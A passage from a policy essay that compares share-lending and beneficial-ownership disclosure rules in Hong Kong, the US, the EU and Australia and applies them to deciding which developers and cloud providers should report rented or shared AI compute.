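Hong Kong had dealt with many of the same problems some years earlier, but it simplified a different part of the rules. The SFC was concerned about the number of notices. A large custodian may lend and take back shares in one company many times a month, and Hong Kong's ordinary rules also require a substantial shareholder to report a change in the *nature* of its interest. Lending shares is such a change, because the owner swaps its shares for a right to recall them. The fund in the example could therefore have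 to file a notice for each loan and each return, even though its percentage stayed at 8%.

The SFC's solution depends on the lending pool, which its *Guidelines for the approval of corporations as approved lending agents* define as the shares in a company that an agent has available to lend for its clients, plus those it has already lent and can still recall. Lending a share therefore doesn't change the size of the pool. An approved agent reports when its pool reaches 5% and each time it crosses another whole percentage. Its clients don't have to report the loans and returns it makes for them.

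Hong Kong counts all the shares an agent can lend, while Australia counts only those it has lent. Suppose an agent can lend a client's entire 8% stake but hasn't lent any of it. It would report 8% in Hong Kong and nothing in Australia. If it then lent 6%, it would report 6% in Australia and have nothing to add in Hong Kong. The Australian figure changes more often, but it gives a better indication of where the shares are.

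Hong Kong treats brokers more generously. Under the SFC's *Securities and Futures (Disclosure of Interests—Securities Borrowing and Lending) Rules*, as made in December 2002, a licensed broker can disregard borrowed shares if it lends them on or returns them within five business days. Otherwise, it counts them from the fifth day, or from the day it uses them for something else, such as a short sale, if that comes first. In the example, the broker would have to count at most the 0.5% it kept, so it would file no notice.

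Suppose the fund's entire 8% is in an approved agent's pool, and the agent lends 6% to the broker, which immediately lends 5.5% to the hedge fund. In Hong Kong the fund and the agent would each count 8% and the hedge fund 5.5%, for a total of 21.5%. In Australia the total would be 25.5%. Hong Kong's rules greatly reduce the number of notices, but several people can still report the same shares.

Hong Kong also treats an unused right to borrow shares differently. HSBC asked about a borrower with an exclusive arrangement to borrow from an institutional investor. The SFC's *Consultation Conclusions on the draft Securities and Futures (Disclosure of Interests)* (2002) replied that the arrangement didn't by itself give the borrower an interest, which would normally arise when the borrower confirmed a loan of a specific number of shares. An option over particular shares would be different, and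 a restriction on the investor's freedom to sell could also matter. Australia reaches much the same result for prime brokers, but it recognises an interest and then lets the broker postpone counting it.

The simplified rules cover only loans that are fairly safe for the lender. The borrower must provide collateral worth more than the shares, the parties must revalue both every day, and the lender must be able to recall the shares at any time. An approved agent can't lend from its pool to itself or to other companies in its group.

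Most firms that responded to the SFC's draft supported it but asked for wider exemptions, and the SFC granted several. It had planned to exempt only certain institutional investors from reporting loans made through an agent, but extended the exemption to all substantial shareholders after two custodian banks, State Street and Northern Trust, warned that the reporting burden could discourage investors from lending. It refused to let corporate groups leave out shares in the pool of an agent within the group, reasoning that a group could otherwise place shares with an agent to stay below 5%.

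In return for simpler notices, agents must record each loan and return within three business days, keep the record for three years, and produce it within five business days if the SFC asks. An agent that fails to do this loses the exemption, and the rules treat it as having just acquired an interest in all the shares it was lending under the scheme.

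## How do securities rules treat voting rights, derivatives and people acting together?

An investor who borrows a share gets the whole share, including the vote. One investor can also control a share's vote while another gains or loses as its price moves. Several investors with small stakes can agree to use their stakes together. A share register shows none of this, so regulators have had to define a large holder without relying on legal title.

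### The American test: power to vote or sell

In the United States, an investor has to report once it is the "beneficial owner" of more than 5% of a class of a listed company's shares. Rule 13d-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published in the eCFR as *Determination of beneficial owner*, defines a beneficial owner as anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, or to direct someone else's vote or sale. That power can come from "any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship, or otherwise", so an informal promise can be enough.

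A person also counts shares they have a right to acquire within 60 days, for example by exercising an option or revoking a trust. Suppose a retired founder has 6% of a company in an account she can close at any time, and she lets her son decide how to vote the shares and an adviser decide when to sell them. All three are beneficial owners of the same 6%.

The 60-day limit matters most for options. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and an investor owns 4 million and has an option to buy 2 million more that it can exercise in 90 days. For now, the investor counts only its 4% and has nothing to report. In 30 days the option will come within the limit, and the investor will have to report 6%. But if the investor acquired the option to influence control of the company, it must count all 6 million shares immediately. If the company would issue new shares to satisfy the option, the investor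 divides by 102 million, which gives 5.9%.

The SEC also treats someone as a beneficial owner if they use a trust, a proxy or any other device to avoid beneficial ownership as part of a "plan or scheme to evade the reporting requirements". To apply this rule, a court has to decide what the person was trying to achieve.

Such a wide definition would cover many firms with no interest in control, so the rules make exceptions. A bank that takes shares as security for an ordinary loan generally doesn't count them until it has formally declared a default and decided to vote or sell them. An underwriter that buys shares in a public offering to resell them must count only those it still holds after 40 days.

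### Votes transferred for money

The European Union's *Directive 2004/109/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), usually called the Transparency Directive, contains the closest thing to a rule on renting. Article 10 lists eight situations in which a person may have to report votes attached to somebody else's shares. One is an agreement for the "temporary transfer for consideration of the voting rights in question". Under such an agreement, an investor pays to use a shareholder's votes temporarily, and the shareholder can keep the shares.

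Either party or both may have to report. Under an implementing provision, *Shareholders and natural persons or legal entities referred to in Article 10*, each party must report if its own votes cross a threshold. Suppose a pension fund with 8% of a company sells an activist investor the votes on 6% for six months. The activist rises above the 5% threshold, and the fund, left with the votes on 2%, apparently falls below it. They can file a joint notice, but each remains responsible for it.

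Read literally, the directive's slightly awkward wording attributes to a person the votes that "a third party" has under the agreement, and that person sounds more like the seller of the votes than the buyer. In practice the notice should identify both. The notes to the British notification form, reproduced on the website CapEdge, list the person who acquires the votes and the person who temporarily gives them up.

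Under the 2004 text, a person has four trading days to report after learning of the acquisition or of the possibility of voting, even if the transfer takes effect later. An activist who signs an agreement in March for votes it can use from June therefore reports in March.

### Votes without exposure, and exposure without votes

Company law usually ties votes to shares because people who stand to gain from a company's success have a reason to vote sensibly. In *The New Vote Buying*, Hu and Black (2006) describe how hedge funds had learned to separate votes from economic stakes. They use "empty voting" for cases where an investor's votes substantially exceed its economic stake, and "hidden (morphable) ownership" for an undisclosed economic stake that the investor can turn into votes when it needs them. Perry Corp., an American hedge fund, provides an example of each.

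In 2004 the drug maker Mylan Laboratories agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals at a high price. Perry owned 7 million King shares and stood to make $28 million if the deal closed. But Mylan's share price fell sharply after the announcement, and its shareholders still had to approve the purchase. Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan, becoming its largest shareholder, and used derivatives to cancel out any gain or loss on that stake. It could then vote 9.9% of Mylan's shares even though it stood to gain if Mylan overpaid for King.

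Carl Icahn, another large Mylan shareholder, sued. His case became moot when Mylan abandoned the purchase because of accounting problems at King. In 2009 Perry paid $150,000, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle the SEC's complaint that the firm had failed to disclose its Mylan stake. The SEC did not address the accusation of vote buying.

Perry had already done the reverse in New Zealand. In June 2001 it gave notice that it no longer held 5% of the company Rubicon. A year later it announced that it held 16%, having bought 31 million shares from two banks just in time to vote at a shareholder meeting. In between, it had kept its economic stake through contracts with the banks, which had bought Rubicon shares to hedge their exposure. New Zealand's disclosure rule, like the American one, was based on power over shares, and Perry successfully defended its decision not to disclose the economic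 stake under New Zealand law.

Hu and Black point out that only the company can change the total number of votes or the total economic stake, so if one investor has more votes than economic exposure, someone else must have fewer. In the Rubicon case, the banks had the votes on 31 million shares and little reason to care about the share price.

They found over twenty examples, nearly all since 2002, but some were only market rumours. They acknowledged that nobody knew how common the practice was. In *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments*, Hu and Hamermesh (2024) argue that the separation of votes from economic interest has become increasingly widespread among institutional investors.

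Empty voting isn't always harmful. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners, which held about 1% of the property company British Land, borrowed almost 42 million shares and voted over 9% of the company's shares in favour of breaking it up. Hu and Black think this may have put useful pressure on weak management, which is partly why they recommended better disclosure before any restriction. They wanted regulators to treat economically identical positions alike, and to collect information on stakes that lose money when the share price rises as well as those that gain.

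### CSX and the cash-settled swap

American courts took up hidden ownership in a fight over CSX, a large railroad company. Two hedge funds, The Children's Investment Fund Management (TCI) and 3G Capital Partners, thought CSX could be worth much more under different policies. They bought some shares, but TCI took a large part of its position through cash-settled total-return equity swaps. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011) explains these swaps.

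In such a swap, a bank pays a fund whatever the fund would have earned by owning a given number of shares, and the fund pays the bank interest on their price. Suppose the shares are worth $100 million and the interest rate is 5%. If the price rises by 10% in a year and the company pays $2 million in dividends, the bank owes $12 million and the fund owes $5 million, so the fund gains $7 million. If the price falls by 10% instead, the fund loses $13 million. At the end they settle in cash, and the fund has no right to the shares.

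The bank doesn't have to own any shares either, but it usually buys as many as the swap covers, so that its gains on the shares match what it owes the fund. TCI knew the banks would probably do this, and it spread its swaps among several of them so that none would need to buy more than 5% of CSX and have to report its holding. TCI could not be certain how the banks would vote. As a contest for seats on CSX's board approached, it reduced its swaps and bought more shares.

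The two funds reported themselves as a group on 19 December 2007, and in January 2008 they nominated candidates for the board. CSX sued in March. On 11 June, two weeks before the shareholder meeting, the trial court ruled that TCI should have reported much earlier. The court relied on the clause against evasion, finding that TCI had used the swaps to avoid becoming a beneficial owner as part of a scheme to escape reporting. It did not decide whether an ordinary swap gives a fund power over the bank's shares.

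The trial court ordered the funds not to break the reporting rules again but let them vote. The appeal court agreed in September 2008 that they could vote all their shares, because the other shareholders had the information for about six months before the meeting.

In July 2011, three years after the meeting, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained that decision and cancelled the order about future reporting. Its three judges disagreed about swaps, so they left the question open. Schulte Roth & Zabel (2011), a law firm that had represented the funds, concluded that the matter "remains in flux".

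One of the judges, Ralph Winter, thought that a swap alone doesn't make a fund the owner of the bank's shares. In a proxy fight, the fund would have to pay both to end the swap and to buy shares at the market price. He would have decided differently if the fund and the bank had an understanding about how the bank would vote, or that the bank would buy the shares as a hedge or sell them to the fund when the swap ended.

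Such an understanding is very hard to prove because neither side has to promise anything. A bank that no longer needs its hedge will usually want to sell the shares, and the fund is an obvious buyer. Hu and Black observe that this kind of access to votes depends on market custom and that outsiders generally can't verify it. Perry's sudden 16% stake in Rubicon shows how effective such access can be.

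In 2010 Congress provided that buying or selling a swap based on shares makes someone a beneficial owner only to the extent that the SEC says so by rule. In 2011 the SEC readopted the relevant parts of Rule 13d-3 unchanged, so that the existing test would still apply to swaps.

The SEC's 2023 *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* clarified what large holders must disclose about derivatives in their filings. The SEC had proposed treating some holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners, but it issued guidance instead. Broadly, a derivative counts toward ownership if it gives the holder power over the shares or a right to acquire them within 60 days, or if it is part of a scheme to avoid reporting. A fund with 3% of a company in shares and 3% in ordinary swaps therefore still has nothing to report.

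### Counting derivatives directly

Australia has chosen to count the exposure itself. From 4 December 2026, an investor must add its "deemed economic interests", which arise mainly from derivatives that follow the share price, to the shares over which it has power. Its associates' holdings count too. According to ASIC, the investor has to report if the total would amount to 5% of the votes. The fund in the last example would report 6%, regardless of whether it had an understanding with a bank or why it preferred swaps.

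Hong Kong has done something similar for much longer. Charltons' *Disclosure of interests under the Securities and Futures Ordinance* (2015) explains that an investor must count the underlying shares if it has a right to receive money when their price rises. A large shareholder must also report a short position, which gains when the price falls, once that position reaches 1%, and can't subtract it from its shares. If Mylan had been a Hong Kong company, Perry would have had to disclose both its 9.9% stake and the hedges that cancelled it out.

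Besides shares and votes, Europe's 2004 directive covered only instruments that entitled the holder to acquire existing shares "on such holder's own initiative alone, under a formal agreement". Lawmakers have since added instruments with a similar economic effect. The table shows how the different rules treat an investor with 3% of a company in shares and 3% in cash-settled swaps.

| Rule | Does the investor have to report? |
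|---|---|
| United States | No, unless the swaps bring power over shares or a right to acquire them, or are part of a scheme to evade |
| European Union, 2004 text | No |
| European Union, amended text | Yes |
| Hong Kong | Yes |
| Australia, before 4 December 2026 | Generally no |
| Australia, from 4 December 2026 | Yes |

Even before the change, Australia's Takeovers Panel, which settles disputes over bids, expected investors to disclose some derivative positions when control of a company might be at stake. ASIC warns that this expectation can still apply to stakes outside the new definition.

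Wider definitions create new problems in counting holdings. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Major holdings notification* (2025) records a question about a subsidiary that has share options through a trustee. The options count towards the subsidiary's holding, but the questioner could not tell whether the parent company had to add them to its own.

### When several holders count as one

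If three funds each own 2% of a company and agree to act together, they have 6% between them. Without a rule on groups, none of them would have to report.

US securities rules treat people who act together to acquire, hold, vote or sell a company's shares as one person and combine their holdings. This applies even without a written contract, and a court can infer an informal understanding from circumstantial evidence, such as meetings followed by similar trades.

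The court still has to find that the parties' understanding was for one of the purposes in the rule. In the CSX case, the trial judge found that the funds TCI and 3G had formed a group "with respect to CSX securities" by 13 February 2007. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered that finding too vague. Two funds can share research, or press managers for the same changes, without agreeing to buy shares together. The appeals court sent the case back for a finding on whether the funds had combined for one of the rule's purposes, and by what date.

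The date mattered because the two funds' own shares had together passed 5% by 10 April 2007. If they were already a group, their notice was due on 20 April, eight months before they filed it. The market did have some information, though, because CSX had disclosed on 18 April that TCI held a significant economic position and intended to buy more than $500 million of CSX shares.

The European definition is narrower, requiring an agreement that obliges the parties to use their votes together in pursuit of "a lasting common policy" towards the company's management. On that wording, an alliance for a single vote would not count. Parties with such an agreement share the duty to report. The details have varied between countries. When ESMA (2015) compared national practice, Austria had no rules or guidance on when two parties were voting in concert, while Belgium had a definition in statute.

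Hong Kong focuses on agreements to buy shares that also restrict how a party can use or sell them. Each party counts everyone's shares and files its own notice, so three funds with 2% each would each report 6%, and their notices would add up to 18%. The law also presumes such an agreement when a director or controller of a company lends someone money to buy its shares and that person buys them. Charltons notes that nobody can rebut this presumption, although ordinary lending by banks and similar firms is exempt.

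In Australia, an investor adds its associates' holdings to its own. Associates include companies in the same group and people acting in concert with the investor over the listed company's affairs. Sharing an opinion about the chief executive doesn't make two investors associates, but an understanding about how to remove him could.

The usual complaint about broad group rules is that they discourage shareholders from talking to one another. Two pension funds that each own 3% of a badly run company might want to discuss it before meeting its board. If talking could make them a group, their lawyers may well advise against it. The funds would then have less influence over the company's managers, even though the law is meant to protect shareholders.

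Many investors raised this objection in 2022, when the SEC proposed making it clearer that investors can form a group without an agreement. In 2023 the SEC instead issued guidance on the existing law. Under that guidance, shareholders who only exchange views, or discuss a company's performance with its managers, generally do not form a group. An investor that tells others it will soon announce a large stake, so that they will buy first, may well form a group with those who buy. It is hard to know how much useful discussion the rules still prevent, because investors who decide against a meeting leave no record of that decision.

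### Broad tests and narrow ones

A broad test with exceptions can cover contracts that nobody had thought of when the law was written. In Hong Kong, a new kind of derivative counts if it pays out when a share price rises, whatever it is called. But regulators then have to exempt people who plainly have nothing to do with control. Hong Kong exempts derivatives based on a basket of at least five companies' shares, provided that no company makes up more than 30% of the value. Charltons describes the whole regime as "extremely complex" and notes that proposals to revise it after a 2005 consultation were never carried out.

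A narrow test is easier to follow but also easier to avoid. Europe's 2004 text would probably have missed Perry's stake in Rubicon, because Perry had no formal right to the banks' shares. Judge Winter defended this kind of rule because people need to know in advance what they must report. If the rule leaves something out, he argued, investors at least know what they aren't being told. That is reasonable for investors who read the rules closely, but Perry's stake still surprised Rubicon's other shareholders.

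American law combines a test of power over shares with a clause against evasion, which should cover new contracts designed to get around the rules. The clause is slow to use because it requires proof of motive. CSX needed a lawsuit to establish what TCI had intended, and even then the appeal judges could not agree on whether the swaps counted.

A broad disclosure rule does less harm than a broad limit on ownership. An investor that reports unnecessarily wastes some time, while one that wrongly falls under an ownership limit may have to sell shares. Australia, for example, counts exchange-traded options and certain conditional agreements towards the 5% holding that requires notice, even where they don't count under its takeover rules.

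However, failing to report is an offence in both Australia and Hong Kong, so even a rule that only requires notice has to be clear enough to obey. A narrowly worded rule can still be unclear. For example, the 2024 US draft rule on computing clusters would have left many tenants unsure whether they had "possession" of the clusters they rented.

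## Who should report rented, leased and shared compute?

A developer that rents from several cloud providers is usually the only party that knows how much compute it has in total. But the main published proposals rely heavily on the providers, each of which knows only what it rents out. Reports from both developers and providers would work better than reports from either alone. Securities law offers a model for this, though chips differ from shares in ways that affect what each side should report.

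### What the proposals ask for

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose requiring American cloud providers to run bank-style know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone buying enough compute to train a frontier model. The provider would verify the customer's incorporation, directors and beneficial owners, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would tell the government only about customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as a company with unexplained funding, so officials wouldn't get a full list of large customers.

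Cloud providers are well placed to do this because they usually know about very large orders in advance. In 2023, when chips were scarce, a customer spending tens of millions of dollars usually had to negotiate with a sales team. Contracts have since grown to tens of billions, which makes advance notice even more likely. The paper is less definite about companies that use their own chips. It suggests they could keep similar records, but calls for more research and says the government would probably need new legal authority.

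Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, do include in-house compute, so that a company can't avoid oversight by calling its use "internal provisions". They would still require developers to report their training runs, and would check those reports against the cloud provider's records. The provider would mostly hold those records until a regulator asked for them or it suspected a violation, although regulators could also require it to report large training runs unprompted. This is the fullest published case for involving both developers and cloud providers, but it is mainly about training, so a developer with enormous capacity and no large training run would have little to report.

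Other proposals base reporting on data centres or chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a duty on American companies to notify the government of large data centres, frontier training runs and large foreign cloud jobs. Later, the largest data centres would send auditors detailed usage reports, anonymised to protect privacy. An auditor might learn that 70,000 chips were in use, but not who was using them.

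*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for identity checks on buyers of compute and a global registry that tracks chips through the supply chain, so that dangerous training runs can be halted. The registry would show where the chips were, but finding out who was renting them would depend on the identity checks.

The draft rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in September 2024 left it unclear whether tenants, the companies that rent compute, had to report. BIS said in the Federal Register that it needed to know how many companies "have the computing hardware necessary" to develop powerful models, which could include tenants. But Heim and colleagues summarised the original presidential order's clause on computing clusters as covering firms "owning or developing" them, which suggests that even specialists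 weren't thinking of tenants.

Neither the draft rule nor the two cloud proposals would require a developer to report the total capacity it can use, owned or rented. The argument for such a requirement rests on a comparison with securities law. No government has yet applied that approach to compute.

### Five tests of who holds compute

A rule could define the holder in at least five ways. Some have a precedent in rules or proposals about chips, and others come from shareholding disclosure.

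| Test | The holder is whoever... | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Owns the chips | Proposed chip registers |
| Physical operation | Runs the machines from day to day | "Possession" in the American draft of 2024, in its ordinary legal sense |
| Right to use | Has a contract for the capacity, even if it sits idle | The access test in the American rule of November 2026 |
| Power to decide what runs | Chooses the work | Power over a vote, in securities law |
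| Recall or interruption | Can take the capacity back or cut it off | A share lender's right of recall |

The customer who has the right to use compute usually also decides what runs on it. The exceptions are when the customer sublets the capacity or when its contract allows only one kind of work.

Recall is harder to define. Egan and Heim note that a cloud can restrict or shut off a customer's access at any stage, whereas an exporter can't retrieve a chip it has shipped. But using that technical ability against a customer that was paying its bills would normally break the contract. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so the same chips stay in its fleet for years. Clouds also sell discounted "spot" capacity, which they can take back at a few minutes' notice. If a rule counted only the right to recall compute at will, it would cover spot capacity and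 little else. If it also counted the right to cut off a customer that breaks its contract, it would cover every cloud, and probably every bank that can repossess chips when a borrower defaults.

### What accountants call a lease

Companies have to show most leases on their balance sheets but not ordinary service contracts, so accountants need a way to tell the two apart. International and American accounting standards use nearly the same test. A contract contains a lease if the customer pays to control an identified asset for a period of time. Control means the customer gets substantially all the benefit from the asset's use and decides how and for what purpose to use it.

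The asset isn't "identified" if the supplier has a genuine right to substitute another one. The right is genuine only if the supplier can make the swap throughout the contract and would benefit from it. Replacing a faulty machine doesn't count.

Suppose a developer, Lab L, reserves 384 particular racks of GB200s, about 70,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), in a locked hall. L chooses the work and nobody else can use the racks, so the contract probably contains a lease. If the contract instead promises L 70,000 H100e from a pool of 100,000, and the cloud provider moves L's work between machines to keep the pool full, L is buying a service, because the provider can substitute machines and profits from doing so. A share of a pool that isn't tied to particular machines can also be an identified asset only if it is substantially all of the pool, and 70% is too little.

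Many frontier reservations may well pass the test, since Heim and colleagues describe large AI jobs as running on dedicated, single-tenant hardware. But L could train much the same model under either contract, so if only leases counted, a developer could avoid reporting by taking a share of a pool instead. Companies can also leave leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet, and the leases that do appear are recorded as sums of money, which are hard to convert into numbers of chips. The accounts are useful evidence, particularly because auditors have already examined them, but the lease test is a poor way to decide who must report.

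### Nine arrangements

The table applies the tests to the usual arrangements. In the recall column, "on default" means the right arises only if the other side breaks the contract.

| Arrangement | Title | Operation | Right to use | Decides what runs | Can recall or interrupt | Lease of the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Landlord, on default | No, the tenant owns them |
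| Leased cluster | Lessor | Usually the lessee | Lessee | Lessee | Lessor, on default | Yes |
| Reserved capacity | Cloud or its lessor | Cloud | Customer | Customer | Cloud, on default | Only if for particular machines |
| On-demand capacity | Cloud or its lessor | Cloud | Customer, while renting | Customer, while renting | Cloud, often at short notice | Rarely |
| Reseller chain | Cloud or its lessor | Cloud | Reseller, then its customer | Last customer | Cloud and reseller | Depends on each contract |
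| Laboratory inside a parent company | Parent | Parent | Laboratory, by allocation | Laboratory, within its allocation | Parent, at will | No, there may be no contract |
| Joint venture | The venture | The venture or one partner | Set by the partners' agreement | Whoever has the right to use | Partners, jointly | Depends on the agreement |
| Shared university cluster | University or state | Cluster's staff | Each research group, by allotment | Each group, in its turn | Cluster's staff | No |
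| Model run by a cloud for its own customers | Cloud or its lessor | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud, within its deal with the developer | Cloud | Probably not |

Colocation seems simple because the tenant passes every test except the last, but the tenant is hard to find. In The Straits Times, the analyst Royce Tan says Malaysia is mainly exposed to the American rule through AI facilities and colocation arrangements that use restricted chips. Even a landlord that can't see the final user knows who signed for the hall and how many megawatts they asked for. Ten megawatts can run about 6,900 H100s, so an official could at least use the landlord's records to identify which tenants to ask.

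For reserved capacity, the contract is often the only evidence of how much a customer has. At least one industry analyst says Amazon's data centre in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, is for Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably the only user, but is less sure of this than it is for the campus in Indiana. Under a right-to-use test, Anthropic would count all or only part of this capacity, depending on its contract with Amazon, which the two companies could quickly check.

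A reseller may look like a much larger user than it is. If it rents 20,000 chips and sublets 15,000, it has a contract for all of them but decides what to run on only 5,000. The best solution is probably for each company in the chain to name the next. Egan and Heim make a similar suggestion, that cloud providers investigate sublessors.

Companies can sometimes trace demand for compute beyond their direct customers. Nvidia has told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. So Nvidia had a fair idea of how much of its revenue came from a company that rented compute from its customers.

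A laboratory inside a larger company may have no contract for its chips, because the parent can assign or withdraw them by internal decision. A notice for the whole group wouldn't show the laboratory's share, and Epoch AI says it can't cleanly separate DeepMind's chips from those that serve the rest of Google. A workable compromise would be for the parent to report its total and how much of it the laboratory can use, although outsiders would have no customer contract to check the split against. Heim and colleagues think the incentive to collude on false reports is unusually strong when the developer and provider are the same firm or close partners, and they would subject such pairs to more outside scrutiny.

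For a joint venture, it would be more informative for each partner to count the compute it can use than to count its ownership share or the whole venture. Suppose two companies each own half of a venture with 120,000 H100e, and the threshold is 100,000. If each counts its half, neither reports, but if each counts the whole, as parties to a share-buying agreement do in Hong Kong, both report 120,000. If each counts what it can use, a partner entitled to 90,000 would count that, or all 120,000 if the agreement let it take over the other's share.

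If 300 research groups at a university share 12,000 chips, the average is 40 per group, though one group could have the entire cluster for a weekend. Asking every group to report would be pointless. The university should report as the operator and name any group with a standing claim to a large part of the cluster.

The last arrangement in the table is the hardest, because three parties have some influence over the chips. The cloud company decides how many to assign to the model, its customers send the requests, and the developer made the model. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, but include more flexible services on which customers can run their own work. The exclusion makes sense for the cloud company's customers, who get only the model's answers, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should count the chips.

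If whoever decides what runs on a chip should report it, then chips that the developer can't move to research belong in the cloud provider's total. Anthropic's case is less clear because it pays for such chips. It should count them if paying also gives it the right to reassign them. Otherwise, it could list them separately so that readers can compare it with OpenAI on the same basis.

### One developer, two clouds

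Suppose a finance company owns 100,000 H100e and leases them all to Cloud A, which runs them. Lab L reserves 70,000 and a second developer, Lab M, reserves 20,000, which leaves 10,000 for Cloud A to rent out by the hour. Lab L rents another 40,000 from Cloud B, which owns and runs 60,000 in all. Anyone with at least 100,000 must file a notice.

| Test | Who reports | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Finance company | 100,000 |
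| Physical operation | Cloud A | 100,000 |
| Right to use, including capacity passed on | Cloud A and Lab L | 100,000 and 110,000 |
| Right to use, excluding capacity passed on | Lab L | 110,000 |
| Power to decide what runs | Lab L | 110,000 |
| Recall or interruption, at will | Nobody | None |
| Recall or interruption, including on default | Finance company and Cloud A | 100,000 each |
| Accounting lease | Cloud A, and Lab L if both its reservations are for particular machines | 100,000 and 110,000 |

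The tests of title, operation and recall all miss L, the developer with the most compute. The accounting test is unreliable because it misses L if either of L's contracts is for a share of a pool. A test based on title or operation does produce a notice, but an official could reasonably conclude from it that the finance company or Cloud A was the one to watch.

Requiring Cloud A to name its customers would help a little, but the official would learn only that L had 70,000 chips there, which is below the threshold. Cloud B would file nothing, because it has only 60,000 chips. The official could add up L's 110,000 from the clouds' reports only if Cloud B also had to name L. A cloud's duty to list its large customers therefore has to start well below the level at which a developer must report. Anthropic's prospectus lists at least seven suppliers, and a developer that spread 100,000 H100e evenly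 over seven would have only about 14,300 with each.

Heim and colleagues worry less about customers who split their work. They argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten clouds to keep every part of a next-generation training run below a threshold set just above today's models. This is a good argument about models far above the threshold, but L is only 10% above it and needs just two clouds. L may not be hiding anything either, since developers also use several suppliers because no single one has enough chips.

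The clouds' reports need to be matched with care, because L might sign with Cloud A through a research subsidiary and with Cloud B in its own name. Egan and Heim propose that clouds record a tax number or similar identifier, along with the customer's beneficial owners. Under the American definition they cite, these are people who have substantial control of the company or own at least 25% of it. A company with many investors may have no one who owns 25%. The name of the ultimate parent company is more useful for adding up compute, and the American rule of November 2026 already requires it in shipment reports.

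Cloud providers could also compare customer lists with each other, but competition law may restrict what rivals can share. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. In its basic form, the providers would learn that they shared a customer but not that the customer had 110,000 H100e. Sending both lists to a government office would be simpler. Ansari rates using providers' billing records as possible today but puts customer checks a step further off, because they need coordination between providers.

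L can calculate the figure by adding up its own contracts. But it might leave one out, so it makes sense to have the cloud providers' reports as well.

### What carries over from share lending

The most useful idea in the Australian rules is that a share can have more than one holder, because the power to use it and the power to recall it are separate. In the two-cloud example, L decides what runs on 70,000 of Cloud A's chips, Cloud A can cut L off if it breaks the contract, and the finance company can repossess the chips if Cloud A stops paying. These powers coexist, so lawmakers can ask each company to report the power it has without deciding which one "possesses" the cluster.

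Europe's rule on votes transferred for money may be a closer match than the share loan. Under that rule, the seller stops counting the votes it has sold. Applied to compute, Cloud A would count only its 10,000 unreserved chips and would file no notice. The Australian approach, which keeps the lender within the disclosure rules, suits compute better because Cloud A knows where the chips are and who is using them.

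The American 60-day rule on rights to acquire shares is also a model for counting capacity that a customer has contracted for but can't use yet. Under such a rule, Google would have started counting the 110,000 chips it rents from SpaceX in early August, two months before the rental began. Developers often contract for compute long before anyone switches it on, so a rule like this could give officials some warning with little added burden.

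### Where compute differs from shares

The right to recall compute is worth less than the right to recall lent shares, so it is a weaker reason for treating a cloud as a holder. A fund that recalls its shares before a shareholder meeting can cast as many votes as if it had never lent them. Compute is used continuously, and recalling it doesn't undo the work already done. If Cloud A cut L off after 60 days, 70,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would already have done about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, more than the threshold in California's SB 53. L could save the partly trained model and continue training it on another company's chips.

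Share borrowers can also do more with the asset than cloud customers can. A borrower can sell shares to a stranger an hour after receiving them, which is why ASIC lets lenders ignore later trades. A cloud customer can't sell the chips it uses, which stay in the provider's racks, though it can sublet its access if the contract allows. Notices from compute owners and operators would therefore stay accurate for longer than those from share lenders. The exceptions are tenants with physical control of the machines, such as the companies that shipped GPUs abroad from rented space in Malaysia.

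A cloud provider also knows far more about its customer than a share lender usually knows about what happens after the loan. It has the contract, and its billing records show how many chips the customer had and for how long. As Heim and colleagues explain, it controls the network even if the customer rents bare machines and installs all the software. It could report that L had reserved 70,000 H100e, but it can't normally see the customer's code or data, so it could at best use network traffic and power consumption to estimate whether L was training a model.

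These differences suggest that L and Cloud A should report for different reasons. L should report because it decides what a very large amount of compute does, and its reporting threshold should count all the compute it can use. Cloud A should report mainly because of what it knows. Its duty is closer to a bank's duty to identify customers than to a shareholder's duty to disclose a stake, and could reasonably apply to much smaller contracts.

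### Counting the same chips twice

If the finance company, Cloud A and Lab L all reported, their notices would total 310,000 H100e, although the two clouds have only 160,000 chips between them. Share lending has the same effect, as when an 8% block of shares led to notices totalling 19.5%.

Duplicate reports of the same chips don't make it harder to identify the leading developers, because L's figure of 110,000 is still correct. But adding up the notices to estimate national capacity would give nearly twice as much equipment as there is.

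A company therefore has to state in each notice whether it is reporting as owner, operator or customer, and name the other parties. Cloud A might report that it operates 100,000 H100e leased from the finance company, with 70,000 reserved by L and 20,000 by M. L would report 70,000 as a customer of Cloud A and 40,000 as a customer of Cloud B. For a national total, officials would add up only the operators' figures, since each machine normally has one operator and one address. To rank developers, they would add the compute each developer owns for its own use to the compute it rents, leaving out any it has passed on to others.

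The national total could still be too low. In the example, operators' notices would give a total of 100,000, because Cloud B is too small to report its own capacity. L's notice shows that Cloud B has at least 40,000, which raises the total to 140,000. The remaining 20,000 would not be counted unless operators had a lower threshold as well.

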